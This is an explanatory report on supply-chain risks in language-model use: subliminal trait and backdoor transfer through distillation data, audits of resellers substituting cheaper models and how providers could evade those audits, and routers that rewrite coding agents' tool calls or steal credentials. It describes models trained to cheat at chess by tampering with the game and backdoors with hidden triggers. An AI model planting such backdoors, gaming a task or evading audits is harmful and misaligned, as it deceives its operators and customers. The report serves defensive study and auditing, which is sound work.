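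The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Why the shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument, which *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) outlines. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs shift by roughly JΔ, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes.

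The student now takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If the training program measures the mismatch by squared error, the step is

step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the step by Δ shows whether the student is moving in the same direction as the teacher did:

Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Because a square can't be negative, the student never moves against the teacher's change. If that change affects the outputs at all, the student moves at least partly in the same direction, even when the inputs aren't about owls.

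The argument requires both models to have the same J, which they do when they start from the same weights, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also explains. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different, and most of the mismatch between the outputs may be unrelated to the teacher's preference, so the student could move in any direction.

The proof covers only one training step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training in a small model that recognises handwritten digits. The student's steps stayed weakly but consistently aligned with the teacher's trait. The argument helps explain subliminal learning, but it doesn't predict which traits a language model will pass on or how strongly.

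Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more specific explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity in roughly one direction, and that a student model trained on numbers the instructed model generates learns nearly the same shift. Adding this shift directly to a copy not trained on the numbers reproduced much of the preference for cats. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why the effect rarely passes between them.

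### When the effect disappears

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found subliminal learning much more fragile than the owl experiment suggests. It occurred when they trained only an adapter, but not when they trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with adapters. Adapter size mattered too, since a preference for cats passed on best with a small adapter and one for eagles with a larger adapter. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

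The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without one. The rate before training was 8.9%.

These limits would not protect the insurer well, because it trains an adapter and would probably use the same system prompt in training and with customers. Also, the most consistent results have come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

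### More than a favourite animal

A liking for owls is harmless, and a simple prompt can also produce it. Dubiński and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original study, tested whether a student could acquire more complex behaviour. Some teachers had learned to count letters, and their students trained on answers to unrelated instructions. Others had learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, or to cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game, and their students trained on number sequences.

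| Behaviour | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French after a woman's name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% after a man's name |
| Trying to cheat at chess | nearly every game | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The French rule is a backdoor. Reading every line of the student's data would not have revealed its trigger or its response, because the data contained only numbers.

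However, the students in the French and chess experiments shown here learned from both text and the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each point. A company that distils its own model has these probabilities, but someone who buys a dataset normally gets only the text. With text alone, the backdoor experiment used 4.5 million number sequences instead of about 90,000, and the share of answers the student gave in French peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

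The ability to count letters passed from one model to another through only 11,000 examples of ordinary text. It did not pass to Nemotron, which has a different base and scored 9.8% before the same kind of training and 9.5% after. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it could learn the task. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as proof that such transfer is possible, but do not claim to know how much it matters in commercial training.

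### What a buyer can check

Reading or filtering a dataset can still catch the wrong advice and insecure code that cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues recommend the closest checks for data used near the end of training. But a filter that judges each example by its content won't flag a list of ordinary numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns behind subliminal learning as invisible to human inspection.

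More sophisticated filters have not solved the problem. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that filtering with these estimates is unreliable. Dataset buyers therefore need to know where the data came from. If a language model wrote it, the seller should be able to specify the model, its system prompt and any fine-tuning it had. The insurer should ask for these details about its public dataset of customer-service conversations, which a model could easily have written.

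A firm that trains on another model's outputs can lower the risk, but not eliminate it, by choosing a teacher built on a different base model from its own. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a deliberate form of data poisoning worked between different models and survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. Using a different base also doesn't address emergent misalignment, which comes from the content of the examples and can affect any model that learns from them.

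Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually can't inspect its training data. The parent tag on Hugging Face names the model the uploader started from, but not the model that generated the training examples. A useful bill of materials would have to list both, and lineage tests could help verify the starting model.

The buyer can also test the finished model with questions unrelated to its job. If 20% of its answers to suitable questions were misaligned, a sample of 20 would include at least one misaligned answer about 99% of the time. If the rate were 1%, the buyer would need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. The questions should be varied, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model can acquire traits related to its teacher's as well as the same trait. Even a varied test may miss a fault that appears only under certain conditions.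 Betley and colleagues also trained models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger.

Measurements inside a model may give an earlier warning than test questions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. The insurer could try this on the model it downloaded, but it would first need a sparse autoencoder for that model.

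## The shadow API audit: whether a provider serves the model it names

The insurer can hash a model it has downloaded, scan it, and measure its internals. But for its hard letters it rents a model through an API that returns only text. The provider could charge for the model it advertises while answering with a cheaper one, and a single reply would seldom reveal the substitution.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such substitution among unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs. A shadow API claims to offer a proprietary model such as GPT-5, sells access on its own credentials, and does not document how requests reach the model. They excluded Microsoft's Azure, which publicly documents its arrangement with OpenAI, and OpenRouter, a large router that discloses where it sends requests.

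Customers use shadow APIs because the official ones can be expensive or unavailable in their country. OpenAI, for example, does not offer its API in China or Russia.

### Seventeen services in 187 papers

The team started with papers that two leading AI conferences accepted in 2024. It found 92 projects whose code called a language model through an API, and 21 of them used a shadow API. It then searched GitHub for the web addresses of those shadow APIs and repeated the search whenever a new service turned up. It found 17 services in total, which appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

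For close testing, the team picked three popular services that were open to anyone and offered a wide range of models. It calls them A, E and H. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which gave 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model sold by one service. The team compared these endpoints with the official APIs between September and December 2025.

### What a drop in scores can prove

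The most striking result was for Gemini-2.5-flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a test of legal reasoning, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers than through Google's API.

When Zhang and colleagues fingerprinted the resellers' three endpoints, all of them matched the real Gemini-2.5-flash. This model can spend extra tokens on reasoning before it answers, and those tokens cost money. The researchers suspect that the resellers switched the reasoning off or cut it short.

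They present this only as a conjecture. A length limit could also have cut answers off, or a hidden instruction could have interfered with them. The three resellers agreed with Google's API on almost exactly the same share of the medical questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%, so they probably had something in common, perhaps a supplier or the software that forwards requests. Eleven of the 17 services run on the same open-source program or on versions derived from it.

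Substitution can also leave scores almost unchanged. The model that service H sold as GPT-4o-mini behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When the team tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 42.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 44.6% for the real GPT-4o-mini, so a customer who used only that test would not have noticed the substitution. The gap was wider on a mathematics competition, at 3.3% against 14.4%, but that is a difference of only about three questions out of 30.

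The more expensive endpoints did not lose less accuracy than the cheaper ones, though 24 endpoints is a small sample.

### Fingerprinting by distance to known models

Asking a model its name does not reliably identify it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese found in *LLMmap* (2024) that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4 and that a Qwen model named DeepMind as its developer. A dishonest provider could also tell a model in its system prompt which name to give.

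*LLMmap*, the fingerprinting method that the CISPA team used, relies on questions that different models answer very differently. The same model must also answer them similarly when its system prompt or settings change. One example is "What's the size of your training set?" Models usually invent the answer, but different models tend to invent different answers.

The tester sends about eight such questions. A neural network trained for the purpose turns the questions and answers into a vector, a, which serves as the fingerprint. The tester then compares it with the stored fingerprint, b, of every model in a database, using the ordinary distance between two points:

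distance = √Σᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

The nearest stored model is the match. In their own tests, Pasquini and colleagues identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

The method always produces a nearest model, even when the right one is not in the database, so the distance matters as well as the name. OpenAI's own GPT-5 API was a distance of 13.1 from the stored GPT-5 fingerprint. The "GPT-5" endpoints at services A and E were closest to GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model, but at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, so they did not look much like anything in the database.

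### Testing whether two sets of answers match

The second test, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), needs no database. It checks only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model with the same settings.

The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the official API and to the suspect one. For any two answers to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which they contain the same token. The test statistic is

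D = average k (official with official) + average k (suspect with suspect) − 2 × average k (official with suspect)

Suppose each answer has 50 tokens. On average, two official answers agree at 20 positions, as do two suspect answers, but an official answer and a suspect one agree at only 14. Then D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If one model had written all the answers, official and suspect answers would also agree with each other at about 20 positions, and D would be close to zero.

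To check whether chance could explain a D of 12, a program mixes the answers, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates D, repeating this about 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the two sources differ. In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression or a watermark. The test can't show whether the difference comes from another model or, if it does, which one.

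The CISPA team checked both methods on six endpoints it had set up. Three served the model they named, and three served a different one. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged genuine models 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. For the two-sample test, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%.

### Eleven failures out of 24

Fingerprinting matched all eight official APIs to the right model. Of the 24 reseller endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one they advertised. Another three matched the right model but at a suspiciously large distance.

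| Model advertised | Match at service A | Match at service E | Match at service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | correct |
| GPT-5-mini | correct | correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | correct |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | correct | correct | correct |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | correct | correct | correct |
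| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | correct | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

If all 24 endpoints served the models they named, a 3% false-alarm rate would produce 24 × 0.03 = 0.72 failures on average. If the results were also independent, the chance of 11 or more failures would be about one in 30 billion. The 3% figure came from genuine versions of only three models, so the exact odds are unreliable, but chance alone is a very poor explanation for 11 failures.

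The matches are less reliable evidence of which model was running. The two GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on the mathematics competition, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. The two-sample test also found that both endpoints differed from OpenAI's, so something was probably wrong with them, but GLM-4-9B may just have been the closest match in the database.

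Only six of the 11 failures clearly look like cost-cutting by the reseller. Four matched a small open-weight model, and two matched DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the long reasoning that DeepSeek-Reasoner customers pay for. Two others matched a larger model from the same company as the advertised one, and two matched a newer Gemini. The last matched a dated version from DeepSeek's own series, so service A may only have been out of date.

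Zhang and colleagues do not extend these findings to the other 14 services. The three they tested varied widely, with five failures at A, two at E and four at H. The team found the services through academic code, so the results are weak evidence about resellers that serve mainly businesses. A reseller can also change its supplier overnight, so a service that passed in December 2025 might fail now.

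### Why outside tests miss subtle changes

The CISPA test endpoints replaced the advertised model completely. A provider that swapped models more carefully would be harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways to avoid detection.

A provider can serve a quantized, or compressed, version of the model it names, which costs less to run. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantized versions. Accuracy was around 50%, no better than chance, although similar classifiers can distinguish unrelated models about 98% of the time. Benchmarks were little better at detecting quantization. Quantizing Llama-3-70B lowered its score on a broad test of knowledge only from 78.17% to 77.84%. The two-sample test also had much less power in this study than Gao and colleagues had reported. It usually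 detected quantized versions of the smaller models less than 20% of the time.

A provider can also answer most requests with the real model and the rest with a substitute. If the substitute answers a share s of the requests, D falls to about s² of its value under complete substitution, because D measures a squared distance. When s is 20%, D is about 4% of that value, and Cai and colleagues found that the test then did no better than chance.

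Finally, a provider can recognise the audit, because benchmark questions are public and few ordinary customers send the same odd prompt ten times. The provider could then route those requests to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

Log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, would reveal much more than text does, because even small changes to the weights alter them noticeably. But the tester needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and the scores also vary slightly with hardware and software. Some providers don't return them.

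### Honest hosts also differ

Tests sensitive enough to catch subtle cheating also tend to flag honest providers. A dozen inference providers may legitimately offer the same open-weight model, and their versions are seldom identical.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from ordinary commercial providers that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released, and some were further from Meta's version than a different language model would have been. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports a live audit that compared pairs of providers selling the same model and flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. The paper attributes this to quantization and to differences in low-level software.

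Hidden system prompts are another cause. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scanned 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% departed from the model's official chat template, some by adding instructions the customer never saw. The researchers then added system prompts to five models without changing the weights. The two-sample test wrongly reported a different model in ten of 15 trials, including three in which the added prompt was a single space.

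This matters for the CISPA audit because resellers may well add prompts. An adapted version of *LLMmap* gave three false alarms in the same 15 trials, or 20%. At that rate, about five of 24 honest endpoints would fail, and the chance of 11 or more failing would be about 0.4%. The fingerprinting result is therefore fairly sound, but the two-sample results deserve more caution.

Developers also care about these differences, since customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. In 2025 Moonshot AI published K2 Vendor Verifier, which compares hosts of its open-weight model Kimi K2 with its own API. It sends each host the same requests and checks whether the model calls tools when it should and formats the calls correctly. A small error in a host's software can break a tool call even if the model's prose seems fine.

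A developer can also degrade its own model by accident. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three overlapping bugs had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users complained before the company understood what was wrong, and its evaluations had missed the problem. A customer running a two-sample test during those weeks might reasonably have suspected that a different model was being served.

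### Newer tests

Wang and colleagues designed *AgentProv* to tolerate hidden prompts. It records which tools the model chooses and ignores the model's wording. For example, the tester might ask the model to send an email and offer it equivalent tools for Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. Models have stable preferences among such tools, apparently because of their training. The tester runs each of 20 situations 50 times, with the tools in random order, and compares how often the model picks each tool with how often a trusted copy does. The 1,000 requests usually cost less than a dollar.

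*AgentProv* distinguished all 630 possible pairs among 36 open-weight models, and hidden prompts caused only one false alarm in 15 trials. Nine OpenAI models bought through OpenRouter all matched the originals. This is some evidence that a documented router can deliver the advertised model, though a test of one company's endpoints doesn't show that others do the same.

A provider can still pass the test by mixing in enough answers from the genuine model. An endpoint passed when it answered half the requests with the real GPT-4o and half with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues point out that having to serve the genuine model so often limits the benefit of cheating, but a provider that replaced half of its GPT-4o answers would still save a lot of money.

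*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is better at detecting substitution when only a small share of the answers come from another model. It runs the advertised model locally and calculates how unlikely each of the API's answers is under that model. An honest provider's settings, such as a higher temperature (which makes answers more random), shift the scores of the whole batch together. The method adjusts for this shift, then counts the individual answers that are still very unlikely. If 10% of 200 answers come from a substitute, the other 180 don't make those 20 look more likely.

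The method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Across 26 apparently honest endpoints, its highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. It did badly when the substitute was very similar to the real model. In one setting, it never detected a 10% share of the previous Qwen release, and doubling the number of requests did not help.

Two other methods are designed to make audits harder for a provider to recognise or cheaper to repeat. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each ordinary-looking prompt to the API only once, then ranks the answer among many generated by a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, high, middle and low ranks should be equally common. Both this method and *API-TAIL* need the model's weights, so neither can check a reseller of GPT-5.

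*KBF* (2026) does work for proprietary models, because it compares a reseller with the official API. It fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls. Sixteen controls are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, as were the 13 clean models in Microsoft's backdoor test.

A customer should also expect some false alarms from regular monitoring. If the insurer ran the two-sample test every week at a false-alarm rate of 4.67%, it would get two or three false alarms a year from an honest provider. It would do better to repeat a failed test with new prompts before accusing the provider.

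### Fraud, compression, error and announced change

A failed test can have at least four explanations, and the insurer would respond to them differently.

| Explanation | Is the advertised model answering? | What would help to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | No, or only some of the time | A close match to another model in repeated tests; the provider's routing records |
| Undisclosed compression | Yes, with less precise weights | The provider's written statement of the precision it uses; log probabilities |
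| Error | Usually, but with wrong settings or faulty software | A sudden change from the same provider's earlier answers; its incident reports |
| Announced change | A newer version is | Release notes and the version name in the request |

Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which outside tests can't prove. The CISPA team calls an endpoint's claim deceptive when its fingerprint matches a different model, but says this doesn't establish the operator's intent. A reseller might itself have been cheated by the supplier it bought access from.

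When a provider compresses a model, disclosing the compression matters more than whether the model's name is still accurate. Many customers would accept a quantized model at a lower price if the provider told them about it. The insurer could ask for a contract that states the model's precision and requires notice of any change.

Customers who request a model by a general name can miss a change even when the provider announces it. Providers often use a name such as "DeepSeek-Chat" for whatever version is current, much as "main" refers to the latest version on Hugging Face. A dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 is the nearest equivalent to pinning, but the customer can't check a hash and has to trust the provider to keep that version unchanged.

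### Trusted hardware as proof

All the tests above infer the model from its behaviour. More direct evidence could come from a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that protects a program and its data even from the machine's owner. The processor can also sign a statement of what it has loaded. If the statement included a hash of the weights, a customer could compare that hash with the one the model's developer published.

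Recent NVIDIA chips support this for language models, and the slowdown seems modest. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one such chip. With 64 requests at a time, protection reduced output by about 3%, from 971 tokens a second to 943. Output fell by 15% with a single request, but busy providers rarely run one request at a time.

The customer would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The provider would have to adopt the hardware and let outsiders examine its software, which a cheating provider has no reason to do. A reseller of GPT-5 could not produce the proof by itself, because the proof has to come from the machine that runs the model. The proof would also need to cover the connection, since an intermediary could alter a genuine answer on its way back to the customer.

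A provider can prove which weights it is running and still return bad answers. For PoisonGPT, a valid proof would have shown only that PoisonGPT was running. Anthropic's bugs were in how it served Claude, so a check of the weights alone would have missed them.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that needs no special chips. An outside auditor gives each model a secret set of words to favour in its reasoning summary, the short account of its reasoning that some services show users. The auditor can then count those words to check which model wrote the summary. This method also needs the provider's cooperation, and it checks only the summary, so a different model could still have written the answer.

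### When access ends

A provider that serves the model it names can still stop serving it. Zhang and colleagues at CISPA identified 17 shadow APIs, and four of them closed before the team finished its paper. Anyone who had used one of those four for research could no longer repeat the work through the same service.

Official providers also retire models, usually with notice, and they can end a particular customer's access. In August 2026 OpenAI told Cursor that it intended to cut off access to its models because SpaceX had bought Cursor. It proposed doing so on 12 November, about 11 weeks later. Cursor could still offer its users its own Composer models. An insurer with one provider and many prompts written for one model would have to find a replacement, rewrite the prompts and repeat its tests in that time.

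An open-weight model is safer in this respect because if one host drops it, the insurer can move to another or run its own copy if it kept one. The insurer should still test the new host with its trial letters before switching, since the same weights may give different answers there.

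## The router study: intermediaries that can read and change an agent's traffic

The insurer can receive the wrong answer even if the provider runs the right model. The insurer's hard letters pass through a router, which can read every letter and draft and could change them.

Most internet services encrypt their connections with TLS, the system behind the padlock symbol in a browser. TLS stops outsiders from reading or altering what two computers send each other, but it covers only one connection. Somebody entered the router's address in the settings of the insurer's software, so the first encrypted connection ends at the router, which decrypts the letter without having to break any encryption. The router then chooses a provider and sends the letter on over a second encrypted connection.

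A request may pass through more than one router, because a cheap reseller often buys its access from another reseller. Each router can read the full text, but the customer usually configures only the first and can't see the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

Legitimate routers also change traffic. OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* explains that its router may compress a long conversation, apply safety filters, call tools, or try another provider if one fails. The response doesn't show any of this by default, but customers can ask for a record of it with each request through a feature that is still experimental.

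### Why agents are more exposed than chatbots

A router can do harm more directly through an agent than by altering a draft letter, because an employee might notice the change before posting the letter. The model returns tool calls, which are structured instructions for actions such as running a command or changing a file. The agent carries them out, reports the results to the model, and waits for the next instruction.

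Suppose the insurer let an agent pay small claims. A router could replace the customer's account number with another, and the payment instruction would still be well formed. The agent never sees the model's original instruction, so it has nothing to compare with the altered one. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents are the most exposed because they run commands on a programmer's computer with the programmer's permissions. A router could also replace a package's name with a similar one that the attacker had registered, much as in the typosquatting attacks on npm and PyPI.

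A router that changes nothing can still copy passwords, keys and customers' letters. The customer cannot observe this copying, which affects chatbots as much as agents.

### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested how often routers do these things. They bought access to 28 routers through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

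The researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a summary of the full paper. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. They also exposed canary credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to the routers. These are working keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of one reveals a theft. As further bait, the researchers exposed the private key to a wallet containing a little of the cryptocurrency ether.

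| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The router changed a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package | 1 | 8 |
| It did so only under certain conditions (already counted in the row above) | 0 | 2 |
| Somebody used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Somebody emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. The nine routers that changed tool calls were about 2% of the sample. Paying for a router didn't clearly make it safer. If paid routers led to credential misuse as often as free ones, a sample of 28 paid routers would still contain no cases about 30% of the time.

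These counts are minimums. One of the two conditional routers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other acted maliciously only when the agent was working on a project written in Rust or Go and running commands without asking for approval. Other routers may have had conditions that the tests never met. Some may also have copied credentials without using them during the study.

Most of the study's sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the free routers mostly ran on two open-source templates. The study did not cover enterprise or invitation-only services. The 2% figure is therefore not an estimate for established commercial routers. The results show that some cheap routers are malicious, but they provide little evidence about how Amazon's or OpenRouter's services behave.

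The counts do not seem to have changed since April. Crosley checked them against the full text in October and reported the same figures. Some later papers list 18 routers that abused credentials, apparently by counting the router that led to the wallet theft along with the 17.

### How honest routers get drawn in

An honest router operator may still send customers' traffic through someone dishonest. To study this, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in Chinese forums and chat groups popular with router operators. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens from GPT-5.4, and more than seven sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, passed through the account. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key. Either way, the people running those sessions probably didn't know whose account was handling their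 code.

The researchers also set up decoys on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. These were poorly secured relays, which forward requests as routers do. According to Crosley, the decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other operators then began routing real customers' requests through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions.

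In 401 of those sessions, or 91%, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval. If criminals had owned the decoys, they could have altered a command and expected it to run. The researchers say they kept only totals and scrambled identifiers. All these sessions came through improvised relays, so the 91% may not be typical of Codex users.

If the insurer ran its own router, it wouldn't have to rely on a stranger's, but it would have to keep the software secure. LiteLLM is a popular choice, and attackers had already used its official releases to spread malware. Crosley also describes a separate flaw that let any logged-in user make LiteLLM send its provider keys to an address the user chose. LiteLLM used a denylist to block dangerous settings, but the list missed some. Fixed versions appeared from 9 August.

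### What each defence needs

The simplest defence is to connect directly to the provider, without a router. Some users can't do this because some providers don't serve every country, and those who can lose the convenience of one key and one bill for many models. The other defences depend on different people acting.

| Defence | Who has to act | What it can stop | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
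| Rules that block risky actions | The user | Downloads and installations from unapproved sources | Harm through approved sources; theft of secrets |
| A log that nobody can alter | The user | Nothing, but it helps an investigation afterwards | Any attack |
| Responses signed by the provider | The provider and the user's software | Changes to the signed parts of a response | Theft of secrets; changes to the request, unless the signature covers it |
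| A router sealed in trusted hardware | The router's operator and the user's software | Reading or changing of messages by the operator | Leaks through message length and timing; faults in the hardware or the sealed program |

Liu and colleagues tested rules that let an agent download only from approved websites and install only approved packages. The rules blocked all 1,000 malicious tool calls and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. But the malicious calls were artificial and used unapproved websites or packages, which the rules were written to block. When the researchers simulated an attacker who knew the rules and put the harmful file on an approved site, every attack got through.

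The router study also tested a program that flags unusual tool calls. It caught 89% of altered commands but only half of swapped package names, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls.

Their log adds a new entry for each request and response and never overwrites an old one. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so a million requests would take up a little over a gigabyte. If the insurer discovered that a router was malicious, it could look up which letters and passwords had passed through that router. But the log records only what the insurer received, so the insurer couldn't tell from the log alone whether the provider had sent something else.

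### Four coding agents without a reliable defence

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues tested what happens after a malicious tool call reaches an agent. They wrote 400 malicious actions and inserted them one at a time while Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode worked on three real programming tasks.

Without extra defences, the agents blocked none of the actions. In a separate test with four models behind Claude Code, the attacks lowered the task completion rate by only 1 to 7 percentage points, so users who looked only at the finished work might not have noticed anything.

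Some of the agents have a setting in which a model reviews risky actions, but this didn't help either, because the review requests went through the same router. The researchers did not test Claude Code's default setting, in which a person approves actions, so the results don't show whether human approval would help.

An allowlist of websites and packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious actions. Review by a separate model, which the researchers reached without going through the router, blocked 39% to 64%, depending on the model and the kind of tampering. Both defences also blocked harmless actions, which made up 30% to 44% of the actions the allowlist blocked and 9% to 53% of those the reviewing models blocked.

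The allowlist did much worse here than in the April study, probably because the attacks were more varied. A quarter of them put bugs into the programmer's code, which needn't involve any website or package. The researchers used only three tasks and tried each attack only once per task, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The study also suggests that model review needs a route that avoids the router, but a firm with such a route could often use it for its main model too.

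### Signed responses

If the provider signed its responses, the agent could check a tool call before running it. Liu and colleagues propose signing the model's name, the tool, its inputs, the reason the model stopped, and a random number that the customer's software chooses for each request. The random number prevents a router from replaying an old signed response.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) describes a lighter version that signs only the parts of a response that trigger actions, so routers could still change the rest, for example to convert it to another format. A small program on the user's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. The researchers have tried this version on a widely used relay.

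A provider's signature needs to cover the request as well as the response. Otherwise, a router could add an instruction to the customer's message, and the provider would sign its genuine answer to the altered message. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* shows that a smaller provider already signs the prompt, the output and the model's name together. The company says this proves that the model is authentic, but a provider could sign a false name.

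Signatures would also help detect the fake models found in the shadow API audit. A reseller that answered requests for GPT-5 with a small open-weight model couldn't have produced OpenAI's signature.

No major provider seems to sign its tool calls yet. In April, Liu and colleagues found none that did, and in October Crosley still described such signatures as missing. According to Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key*, OpenAI doesn't sign its API responses, and Anthropic signs Claude's extended reasoning blocks but not its text or tool calls. An agent connected to Claude would therefore have no signature to check before running a command.

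The technology for signing responses already exists, and the blogger meawoppl (2026) argues that every major lab could start using it immediately. In *Feature request*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant objected that OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers, some owned by other companies, and that a secret key is hard to protect in so many places. The participant also asked why the feature would make OpenAI more money than leaving it out. The customer who had requested signatures replied that a separate, better-guarded service could sign the responses afterwards, and that signatures would let people use OpenAI's answers when they have to prove a text's origin. *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a technical standard that combines signatures with a register of the machines each provider has authorised to respond on its behalf.

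### Sealed routers

Even with signatures, a router can read everything. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a router called AEGIS that protects the text from its own operator and needs no help from the provider. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can also be used to prove which model a provider is running.

The customer's encrypted connection ends inside the sealed area, where a small program decrypts the request and forwards it unchanged to one of a fixed list of providers. The operator still chooses the account and handles the billing outside the sealed area, but cannot read the text or send it to another address. The insurer's software sends a letter only after checking that a signed hash of the sealed program matches the version the insurer has approved.

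In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked altered commands, swapped packages, conditional attacks and the copying of secrets. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same program without the sealing added 3.7 milliseconds, so the sealing accounted for about two. The total delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte one, and opening each session took another 12. Since a model often takes about a second to answer, few users would notice the delay on an ordinary request.

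The insurer would still have to make sure that the sealed program was safe. The core of AEGIS is only 851 lines long, so checking it is realistic. When the researchers planted ten faults in the code, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The result is encouraging, but the researchers chose the faults themselves, and a malicious author might hide a fault better.

The operator can also see the length and timing of the encrypted messages, and earlier research has used this information to reconstruct parts of a model's answers. Padding the messages would hide their length, but the prototype doesn't pad them.

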